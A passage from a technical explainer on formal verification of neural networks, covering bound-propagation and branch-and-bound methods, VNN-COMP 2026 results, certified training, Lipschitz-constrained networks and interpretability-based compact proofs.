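Counting unstable ReLUs can also overstate the difficulty. On the full range, changing "less than m + nε" to "at most m + nε" leaves the number of unstable ReLUs the same but makes the property true for every formula. The proof takes one line, because each of the m clauses contributes at most 1 and each of the n variables contributes at most ε.

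Soltanalian showed that hard instances can survive small random changes to a network's weights, so they need not depend on exact coincidences that the somewhat random weights of a trained network would not reproduce. The proof starts with a network whose weights and constants lie between −1 and 1, and adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to each of them. In the construction with four ReLUs per clause, the gap between the two kinds of formula grows in proportion to m and exceeds the total effect of the noise. The noise changes the correct verdict with probability at most e<sup>−m/8</sup>. So no sound and complete verifier is fast on average over the noise for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly, which most theorists doubt.

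The starting network in this theorem was still designed to be hard to verify. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and no theorem here shows that they are easy. Because of the NP-hardness result, Katz and colleagues expected their tool to perform poorly in the worst case, but it still proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks.

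## How verifiers prove a property of one network

A network with 300 ReLUs has too many combinations of active and inactive neurons to check one at a time. Practical verifiers compute bounds that hold for many combinations at once, and split the problem into cases only when those bounds are too loose to prove the property.

A network with two neurons is enough to show how the main methods differ:

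$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

The property is that f(x) is at most 1. It holds because f(x) = |x|, but with no margin, since f reaches 1 at both ends of the input range.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, gives every neuron a lower and an upper limit and works them out layer by layer. If the values x entering a layer lie between l and u, the weighted sums Wx + b lie between

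$$W^+ l + W^- u + b \qquad\text{and}\qquad W^+ u + W^- l + b$$

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. For a ReLU, one applies the function to both limits.

In the example, x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and f is at most 2. This bound is correct but doesn't prove the property. To reach 2, x and −x would both have to be 1. Intervals can't rule this out because they don't record that the two neurons depend on the same input.

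The error grows with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives the example of a layer that turns x₁ and x₂ into x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Adding these two results gives 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2 if both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4 because it ignores that the two results depend on the same inputs. Twenty such layers in a row would make the limits about a thousand times too wide.

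### Linear relaxation

A tighter method bounds each ReLU by straight lines, which keep track of the input. For an unstable ReLU whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0,

$$\lambda z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope λ from 0 to 1. CROWN, a 2018 algorithm, combines these inequalities from the output back to the input, so the final bound is a linear function of the network's inputs.

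In the example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le \frac{x+1}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \le \frac{1-x}{2}$$

The right-hand sides add up to exactly 1. The x cancels, and the property is proved.

The lower bound depends on the slopes. With slope λ for the first neuron and μ for the second, f(x) is at least (λ − μ)x, which can be as low as −|λ − μ|. Slopes of 1 and 0 give a lower bound of −1, while equal slopes give 0, the true minimum. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of all unstable neurons by gradient ascent to tighten the bound.

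Several tools use geometric shapes for the same purpose. A zonotope, for example, represents each value as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns, so terms can cancel as x did here.

Relaxation does not always succeed. The three-neuron network for the larger of two numbers is

$$\max(a, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$$

If a and b lie between −1 and 1, so does the output. Intervals give an upper limit of 3. The best linear bound is

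$$\frac{a+1}{2} - 0 + \frac{b-a+2}{2} = \frac{b+3}{2} \le 2$$

A tool that stopped here would have to return "unknown" when asked whether the output is at most 1. Both methods are sound but incomplete. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says such approximations can make silly mistakes but work well in practice.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem and bound each part separately. If we split the first example at x = 0, plain intervals are enough to prove the property. For x between 0 and 1, the first ReLU outputs at most 1 and the second outputs 0. For x between −1 and 0, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1.

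For the larger of two numbers, one can first split on the sign of b − a:

- If b < a, the third ReLU outputs 0. The first outputs at most 1 and the second only subtracts, so the output is at most 1.
- If b ≥ a, the third ReLU outputs b − a. The best linear bound on the whole output is now b + 1/2, which can be 3/2, so this case needs another split.
  - If a ≥ 0, the output is a + (b − a) = b, which is at most 1.
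  - If a < 0, the output is −(−a) + (b − a) = b, again at most 1.

Three cases were enough, although three ReLUs have eight on/off combinations. Splitting first on the sign of *a* would have led to four cases, so tools use rules of thumb to choose which neuron to split.

Branch and bound repeats these steps until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. Once a case fixes the state of every ReLU, the network is linear there and linear programming gives an exact answer. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, given enough time.

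α,β-CROWN avoids solving a linear program for each case. Suppose a case assumes x ≥ 0, so that ReLU(x) equals x, but the tool still lets x range from −1 to 1. The lower bound is then −1, which is needlessly weak. Because x ≥ 0 in this case, x is at least x − βx for any β ≥ 0, and β = 1 gives a lower bound of 0. The β in the tool's name refers to multipliers like this one, which it also adjusts by gradient methods. These calculations suit graphics processors (GPUs), and Vorobyov and Ilyushin say that the library behind the tool can bound up to hundreds of thousands of cases in one pass.

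### How n splits become 2<sup>n</sup> cases

With n unstable neurons, there are up to 2<sup>n</sup> combinations. Whether a verifier has to visit them all depends on its bounds. Take n separate inputs between −1 and 1 and the network

$$F(x_1, \dots, x_n) = f(x_1) + \dots + f(x_n)$$

with the property that F is at most n. Intervals give an upper limit of 2n. Splitting on the sign of one input lowers the limit by 1, so after k splits it is 2n − k. Every branch therefore needs all n splits, and the proof has 2<sup>n</sup> cases. For n = 30 that is more than a billion. Linear relaxation needs no splits, because it bounds each f(x<sub>i</sub>) by 1.

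Verification is NP-hard, so better bounds can't always avoid the exponential growth, but tools can reduce the number of cases in other ways. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe how NeuralSAT does this with a technique from solvers for logical formulas. When the tool finds an impossible combination of neuron states, it records the combination and skips every later case that contains it. In f, for instance, x and −x can't both be positive.

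### Exact encodings

One can also write the whole question as a formula and give it to a general-purpose solver. For an SMT solver, each ReLU with input z and output y becomes

$$(z \ge 0 \text{ and } y = z) \ \text{ or } \ (z < 0 \text{ and } y = 0)$$

For the first example, the formula also requires x to lie between −1 and 1 and the two outputs to add up to more than 1. If only the first ReLU is active, x would have to exceed 1, and if only the second is active, −x would have to exceed 1. If both or neither are active, the sum is 0. All four combinations contradict the formula's constraints, so the answer is "unsat" and the property holds.

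Mixed-integer programming uses linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU gets a variable δ that is 0 or 1:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,\delta, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1 - \delta)$$

With δ = 1 these inequalities force y = z, and with δ = 0 they force y = 0. The solver then looks for the largest possible output. It usually starts by letting δ take any value from 0 to 1, which allows y to be as high as u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper line from the linear relaxation. It then branches on δ, much like a specialised branch-and-bound tool. Unlike that tool, it solves a full linear program for each case, which gives tighter bounds but takes longer.

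The encoding also depends on tight bounds l and u, which usually come from bound propagation. If the bounds show that a ReLU is stable, that ReLU needs no δ. α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation with the encoding in this way for smaller networks.

| Method | Complete for ReLU networks? | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval bounds | No | How values depend on each other |
| Linear relaxation | No | Some precision at each unstable neuron |
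| Branch and bound | Yes | Predictable running time |
| SMT or mixed-integer encoding | Yes | Predictable running time, and usually the ability to handle large networks |

### Reluplex and ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, an SMT solver for ReLU networks, in 2017. It adapted the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Reluplex treated the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, let their values temporarily violate the ReLU function, and repaired the violations one at a time. It split a ReLU into two cases only if that ReLU needed repeated repairs. Its successor, Marabou, can minimise the total violation over all the ReLUs instead of repairing them one at a time.

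The researchers tested Reluplex on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 parameters each and were meant to replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some instances never finished.

In 2026 three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45 instances in the results. The improvement comes partly from faster hardware and partly from better algorithms. On modern hardware, a deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

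### The 2026 competition

The organisers ran the tools on Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. The top five tools all used a machine with 32 virtual processors, 128 gigabytes of memory and one GPU with 24 gigabytes of its own memory.

The organisers rescaled each tool's points (10 for a correct answer, minus 150 for an incorrect one) so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100. With 24 benchmarks in the regular track, the highest possible total was 2,400. These are the results for the top five and SuperSimple on the track's 3,373 instances:

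| Place | Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances. SuperSimple solved 46%, and did far better at finding counterexamples than at proving properties. Vibecheck was a new entrant that its team at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming agent.

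The 2025 competition ranked seven tools, compared with 13 in 2026, and its regular track had 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. In 2025, NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. Both reports list the same version of NeuralSAT, so its fall to fourth place in 2026 probably doesn't mean that it got worse. It would have come third that year if its 94 incorrect answers had scored zero. Total scores can't be compared between years because they depend on the other tools and the benchmarks.

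### Which networks are hard

The next table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues don't separate timeouts from crashes and "unknown" answers, so the last column includes all three.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 (75%) | 47 (25%) | 0 |
| Encoded 3-SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 100 | 50 (50%) | 50 (50%) | 0 |
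| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 (62%) | 0 | 77 (39%) |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 (80%) | 9 (20%) |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 (64%) | 33 (17%) | 40 (20%) |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 (70%) | 38 (19%) | 23 (12%) |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The largest network, VGG16, was easier to verify than vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Some of the VGG16 specifications let only one pixel vary, which probably leaves few unstable neurons.

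The 3-SAT benchmark uses essentially the same construction as the NP-hardness proof, with formulas of up to 100 variables. Four tools solved every instance. Modern methods can often solve formulas this small easily, even when they come from a family that is hard in the worst case.

These percentages also depend on how the instances were chosen. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes every instance that basic CROWN could prove, so the tools would do better on a random sample of photographs. On a benchmark that one team designed to be hard, α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of 60 instances.

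Not every result counted as "proved" is a proof, because the organisers accept a tool's report that a property holds unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which came twelfth, only samples inputs and estimates the network's extreme outputs, so its results aren't proofs, as its developer says. It still got credit for 115 "proved" ACAS Xu instances. ACT reported proving all 200 vision transformer instances. The benchmark's designers had already removed the instances for which they could find counterexamples, so this benchmark is unlikely to reveal a wrong result. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, so the 123 from α,β-CROWN is a safer figure.

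### The largest networks

VGG16, the largest network in the 2026 competition, classifies photographs with 150,528 input values each. The specifications ranged from changes to one pixel to small changes to every pixel. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each.

Memory is a major obstacle to verifying larger networks. To test memory use, Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for a network with one hidden layer and about a billion weights, but they don't report proving a useful property of it. The computation took 26.8 gigabytes on one GPU. Dividing the work between two GPUs halved the memory on each, but in deeper networks this method has to use intervals for some neurons, which loosens the bounds. In one six-layer network, a bound moved by 792. A second method stores the weights in pieces and assembles each layer only when needed. It gave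 exactly the same bounds as a single GPU and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39%. In branch and bound, though, the adjustable slopes took up more memory than the weights.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers are harder to bound than simple ReLU networks, partly because their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input. For example, when x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds x times x between −1 and 1, although a square is never negative. Researchers have developed tighter bounds for attention, including the adjustable bounds in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

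The competition's vision transformers are still very small, with only two or three layers. They classify about 60% of small photographs correctly and use a simpler form of normalisation than standard transformers. The specifications allow each pixel to change by at most one step on the scale from 0 to 255.

Another benchmark, safeNLP, concerns text, but its networks are small classifiers with 128 hidden neurons. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The specification requires the classifier to give the same answer everywhere in a box around the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence. α,β-CROWN proved this property for 418 instances and refuted it for 662. The proofs do not cover the language model, and a new rewording might fall outside the box.

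As of late 2026, nobody appears to have proved a property of a whole large language model over a continuous set of inputs. Researchers have proved properties of parts of GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds for attention in GPT-2's first two layers, for inputs near five samples. CROWN gave better results than intervals on small models but worse results on GPT-2, so the usual ranking of methods may not hold for larger transformers.

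Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify the simplified networks that researchers use to interpret a language model's layers. Such a replacement network R is useful only if it closely matches the layer M that it stands for. The researchers prove statements of the form

$$\text{for all } h \in H:\quad \|M(h) - R(h)\|_\infty \le \delta$$

where H is a set of possible internal values and δ is the largest difference in any coordinate. For an early layer of GPT-2, they could typically prove a δ below 1 for one type of replacement network. Later layers matched less well. This wasn't just because the verifier's bounds were loose, since a search for bad inputs also found larger differences there.

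Current verifiers can't carry a set of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff build H separately at each layer from the internal values that altered sentences produce. Their proofs therefore don't cover the model's final output. Proving the output robust would be impossible for many sentences anyway, because replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction in 21% of cases.

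*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) gets exact results by covering much less. It verifies a circuit, a part of a network that is supposed to explain some behaviour, at the scale of GPT-2. For each prompt on a fixed list, the circuit reduces to an exact calculation of the scores for the possible next tokens. In one version, the score for token t is a weighted sum of the circuit's final values, with weights u<sub>t</sub>, plus a constant. If every final value can change by up to ε, the top token y stays on top exactly when, for every other token t,

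$$\text{score}_y - \text{score}_t > \epsilon\,\|u_y - u_t\|_1$$

The right-hand side adds up the absolute differences between the two tokens' weights and multiplies the total by ε. The check requires no branching and leaves no "unknown" cases, but it covers only changes at the very end of the calculation. A prompt that isn't on the list needs its own check.

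## Networks designed or trained to be verifiable

The tools in the previous section try to prove properties of a finished network. Developers can also build or train a network so that its properties are easy to prove, though this usually makes the network less accurate.

Ordinary training uses only a finite set of examples. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, points out that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, since robustness is a claim about inputs that aren't in the data. The developer therefore has to put the specification into the training objective or the network's design.

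### Training on the worst provable case

Training reduces a network's average loss, a number that is small when the right class scores well above the others. For an image x in class y, let m<sub>i</sub> be the score of class y minus the score of class i. The usual loss is

$$\text{loss}(x, y) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-m_i}\Big)$$

For robustness, the developer would like to minimise the highest loss that any permitted change to the image can cause:

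$$\min_{\text{weights}}\ \ \text{average over } (x, y) \text{ of } \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \text{loss}(x', y)$$

Computing the inner maximum is as hard as verification, so training uses an approximation. *Adversarial training* searches for a harmful x′ and trains on the worst one it finds, but the true maximum may be higher. *Certified training* uses a proven upper bound on the loss. In the basic form of certified training, interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower bound on each m<sub>i</sub> over all permitted inputs, and training minimises the loss at those bounds.

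Suppose there are two classes and m is 1 at the image itself, but the intervals allow anything from −0.5 to 2.5. The ordinary loss is 0.31 and the certified loss is 0.97. If training brings the certified loss below log 2, about 0.69, the sum in the formula is below 1, so every lower limit is positive and the intervals prove that the network is robust at that image.

IBP training should also leave fewer unstable neurons. If each input x<sub>k</sub> to a neuron can vary by r<sub>k</sub> in either direction, the neuron's weighted sum can vary by Σ|w<sub>k</sub>|r<sub>k</sub> in either direction. For example, if both inputs are within 0.1 of zero, the sum 3x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5 lies between −0.1 and 1.1, so the ReLU is unstable. With weights of 2 and −2, the sum lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so the ReLU is always active. IBP training narrows such intervals to improve the bounds at the output, and a narrower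 interval is less likely to include zero. This argument rests on arithmetic rather than on counts of neurons in trained networks. More direct evidence comes from Kai Xiao and colleagues, who in 2019 added a training term that favours stable ReLUs and made verification 4 to 13 times as fast.

Developers can treat other specifications in a similar way. If a controller's output f(x) must never exceed −B over some range of inputs, they can add the penalty max(0, f(x) + B) to the training loss. A verifier still has to check the trained network over the whole range, because a zero penalty on the training inputs doesn't prove that the bound holds for other inputs.

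### Newer training methods

Pure IBP training restricts a network so much that its accuracy suffers. The 2019 version already began with the ordinary loss and increased the radius slowly. Its successors also mix in adversarial training:

- SABR (2023) finds a harmful input and computes intervals only for a small box around it, inside the permitted region.
- MTL-IBP (2024) minimises a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss.
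- AD-CERT, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, introduced, replaces the adversarial part of that average. The network learns to give the same outputs on altered images as an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives on the originals.

These objectives are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, but this does no harm because the developer runs a sound verifier on the finished network. As with proof-carrying code, the supplier can use any method that works.

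### Results on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves the network is locally robust on. In the table, each colour value can change by up to 2 or 8 steps out of 255. The figures for IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP come from Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, who retuned the older methods. The rest come from Melis and colleagues, who also compiled other researchers' results.

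| Training | Radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered images only | 2/255 | 89.9% | at most 30.7% |
| Adversarial training | 2/255 | 88.7% | about 0 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 69.2% | 56.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 80.2% | 64.4% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| Unaltered images only | 8/255 | 81.3% | at most 0.5% |
| Adversarial training | 8/255 | 73.6% | about 0 |
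| IBP | 8/255 | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.2% | 35.3% |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet (special architecture) | 8/255 | 54.8% | 40.4% |

Of the networks here, those in the "unaltered images only" rows were trained most like ordinary networks. They learned to imitate an adversarially trained teacher, but only on unaltered images. Nobody tried to certify them, so attacks provide only an upper limit on the share of images that could be proven robust, since no such proof can exist for an image that an attack can get misclassified. ResNet-56, a typical ordinary network, classifies about 93% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

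The adversarially trained network for 2/255 withstood a strong set of attacks on 72.4% of images, compared with 68.4% for AD-CERT. It may well be more robust, but α,β-CROWN could not prove it. The "about 0" figure is based on only ten images, none of which the verifier could prove robust within 1,000 seconds, so the true rate could be about 20%. For AD-CERT, attacks and proofs together leave about 3% of images undecided.

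Published figures in this field are probably somewhat too high, because researchers commonly choose training settings using the same test images on which they report results. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate images to choose settings for a perturbation radius of 2/255, every method they tested did worse.

### Why loose bounds can train better

According to Melis and colleagues, training with tighter linear relaxations has consistently done worse than training with plain intervals, even though tighter bounds are better for verifying a finished network. One explanation they report comes from Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter relaxations make the training objective discontinuous and hard to optimise. Training works by small steps that each reduce the loss slightly, and a jump in the loss can make such steps useless.

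Mao and colleagues showed that IBP training changes a network so that intervals become fairly accurate for it. Intervals were loose for the earlier example ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) because its two neurons can't both reach their upper limits at once. If a network has no negative weights, all its neurons reach their upper limits at the same input, and intervals are exact. But such a network can't represent much, because its output never falls when an input rises. It cannot compute |x|, for example. This limitation may be why mixing in adversarial training helps, since it lets the network keep some of the cancellations that make intervals loose.

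Looser bounds don't always work better, though. CROWN-IBP (2020) computes intervals for the inner layers and uses a linear relaxation to bound the output. Kaulen and colleagues retuned it and reached 76.3% standard and 60.9% certified accuracy at 2/255, well above IBP on both. At 8/255, it worked best when training ended with almost all the weight on plain intervals.

### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

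A designer can also build a network so that a certificate comes with every answer. Let F(x) be the network's list of scores. F is *L-Lipschitz* if a change in the input never changes the scores by more than L times as much:

$$\|F(x') - F(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|x' - x\|_2$$

The distance is the ordinary Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of squared differences. Suppose class y leads the runner-up j by a margin M, and the input changes by a distance r. The scores then change by some list d of length at most Lr. The margin shrinks fastest when y's score falls and j's score rises by the same amount. Each can then change by at most Lr/√2, so the margin shrinks by at most √2·Lr. The same limit applies to every other class, and they all start further behind. The answer therefore stays the same as long as

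$$r < \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

If L = 1 and the top two scores are 2.1 and 1.6, the margin is 0.5 and the guaranteed radius is 0.35. This covers two of the three radii that researchers usually report, 36/255 (0.14) and 72/255 (0.28), but not 108/255 (0.42). If L were 10, the same scores would give a guaranteed radius of only 0.035. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't increase the radius, because L also grows tenfold.

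*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary ResNet-56 with a 1-Lipschitz network on one CIFAR-10 photograph. The ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 to the photograph was enough to eliminate that margin. The 1-Lipschitz network's answer was guaranteed to stay the same for every change up to 0.24.

This rule needs only one run of the network for each image. By comparison, Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their selected MTL-IBP networks for a radius of 2/255. But the designer has to know L, and computing the smallest valid L for an arbitrary network is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes. The product of the layers' constants is an upper limit that is easy to compute. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector, and a ReLU's constant is 1.

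The product can be far too high. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, the product is 4 although together they change nothing. Designers therefore favour *orthogonal* matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to train with them:

- Add a penalty for departing from orthogonality. The matrices end up only nearly orthogonal, so L isn't strictly bounded.
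- Compute each matrix from unrestricted numbers by a formula that always gives an orthogonal one. In two dimensions, training can adjust an angle and build the rotation matrix from it.
- Start with orthogonal matrices and change the training steps so that the matrices stay orthogonal.

Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant because they multiply quantities that depend on the input. Such a product can be arbitrarily steep, as x² is for large x. Researchers have built substitutes for these layers, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design for images.

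A known L is useful only if the margins are large. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) tried two training configurations for 1-Lipschitz networks. The network trained for accuracy classified 91.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly but had no certificates as large as 36/255. The one trained for robustness classified 74% correctly and had certificates of at least that size for 64.3% of images. A developer can enlarge the margins by subtracting a fixed amount from the right class's score during training, so that this score has to exceed every other class's by more than that amount.

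Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built much larger 1-Lipschitz networks by replacing convolutions with simple shifts of the image's features. They report these results on CIFAR-10:

| Parameters | Extra generated images | Standard | Certified, 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
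| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

These radii can't be compared with those in the first table, which allow all 3,072 colour values to change by 2 or 8 steps at once. A Euclidean distance of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36 steps, or all of them by about 0.65 steps each. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a network with 70.6% certified accuracy at this distance. The same network classified only 21.0% of images correctly when attacks could change every value by 8 steps.

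### What provability costs in accuracy

The obvious objection to all these methods is that they make networks easier to verify but less accurate. At a perturbation radius of 8/255, AD-CERT's accuracy is 53.7%, about 39 points below that of an ordinary ResNet-56. Adversarial training, which does not aim for provability, accounts for about half of that loss, and the rest comes roughly from making the network provable. At 2/255 the total loss is about 14 points, and provability accounts for two-thirds of it. These shares are rough because ResNet-56 has a different architecture.

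Defenders of these methods reply that they are still improving, and at 2/255 they clearly are. In 2021, a good version of IBP reached 66.8% standard and 52.9% certified accuracy, and AD-CERT is more than 12 points better on both. At 8/255, certified accuracy has risen only from 35.0% to 35.8% since 2021, and well-tuned plain IBP gets 35.4%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. SortNet, which is 1-Lipschitz for the distance in the first table, reaches 40.4% at 8/255. This suggests that a different architecture may help more there than another training objective.

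Larger Lipschitz networks have performed better, but they have also needed more training data. Without extra data, going from 64 to 256 million parameters improved standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 but reduced certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small data set, and adding generated images largely fixed it. Standard accuracy then reached 92.7%, close to that of ResNet-56, but with about 600 times as many parameters. Further gains from data will require ever larger training sets, since Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that each doubling adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

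On ImageNet, a larger and harder set of photographs, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters reached 57.0% standard accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. The best earlier network in the paper's comparison reached 52.3% and 40.7%, using generated images in training. An ordinary ResNet-50, with 25 million parameters, gets about 76% standard accuracy. So the reply is convincing for small changes to small photographs, but much less so for larger changes or harder tasks.

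### Proofs that use the network's mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) shortened proofs about networks they had not trained to be verifiable. They did this by working out how the networks compute their answers. Trying to reverse-engineer a trained network in this way is called mechanistic interpretability.

The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and a different random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The researchers aimed to prove a lower limit on each model's accuracy over all these inputs, which is a different kind of claim from local robustness.

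The attention layer gives larger numbers more weight, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to into the output. If the inputs are 5, 10, 30 and 31, the number 31 gets about 77% of the attention and 30 gets nearly all the rest.

Each proof consists of a program that computes an accuracy limit from a model's weights, a mathematical argument that this limit never exceeds the true accuracy of any model of this design, and a record of the program's run. The run is by far the longest part, so the researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in it. They tried 102 strategies, including these:

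| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the model on every input | 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.92% |
| Treat the parts of the model separately | 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern in the attention weights and the copying | 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% |
| Also simplify two of the weight matrices | 2<sup>21</sup> | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the leftover errors | 2<sup>22</sup> | 0.0003% |

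The second strategy checks only sequences with at most three different numbers and uses them to bound the rest. This makes the proof about four million times shorter than brute force, while lowering the accuracy it can guarantee by less than five points. Further simplification shortens the proof much less and lowers the guaranteed accuracy much more. In general, shorter proofs required more understanding of the model, and more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds.

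The main obstacle is that the model's weights contain many small deviations from the ideal mechanism, which have no visible pattern and which the explanation leaves out. In practice they mostly cancel out, but a proof that doesn't track them individually has to allow for the worst combination. A hundred independent errors of plus or minus 0.1 typically add up to about 1, but could add up to 10. Gross and colleagues found that these worst cases grow quickly as errors pass from one component to the next, until the proved limit is too loose to be useful. Their models had one layer, so deeper models are likely to be much harder to verify.

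Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method later in 2024 to small networks that compute the result of two successive rearrangements of five objects. They could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for fewer than half the networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to compare explanations of a network, whichever method produced them, since a better explanation should give a shorter proof or a tighter limit. Ladner and Althoff's 2026 proofs about single layers of GPT-2 have a similar purpose, but they don't give a limit on the whole model's accuracy.

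## How far one verified result reaches

Each of the 18 proofs about VGG16 in the 2026 competition covers one photograph and a set of small changes to it. The proofs do not apply to other photographs, or to VGG16 after further training.

### What certified accuracy means

Certified accuracy is a count of such local proofs, one for each test image that the network classifies correctly and provably robustly. Ladner and colleagues give these figures for two networks and the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with changes of up to 2 steps out of 255:

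| Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

A timeout counts as a failure, though the network may well be robust at that image. The share of images that a network classifies both correctly and robustly is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the first network, and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the second, wide network. The wide network has lower certified accuracy but could be more robust.

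The 6,604 proofs for the first network support only a statistical claim about other images. If the test images are a random sample, the certified share of new images drawn the same way is 66.0%, give or take 0.9 points, with 95% confidence. The estimate doesn't apply to images from a different source or identify which new images are robust. A user can run the verifier on a new image, but this shows only that the network's answer is stable.

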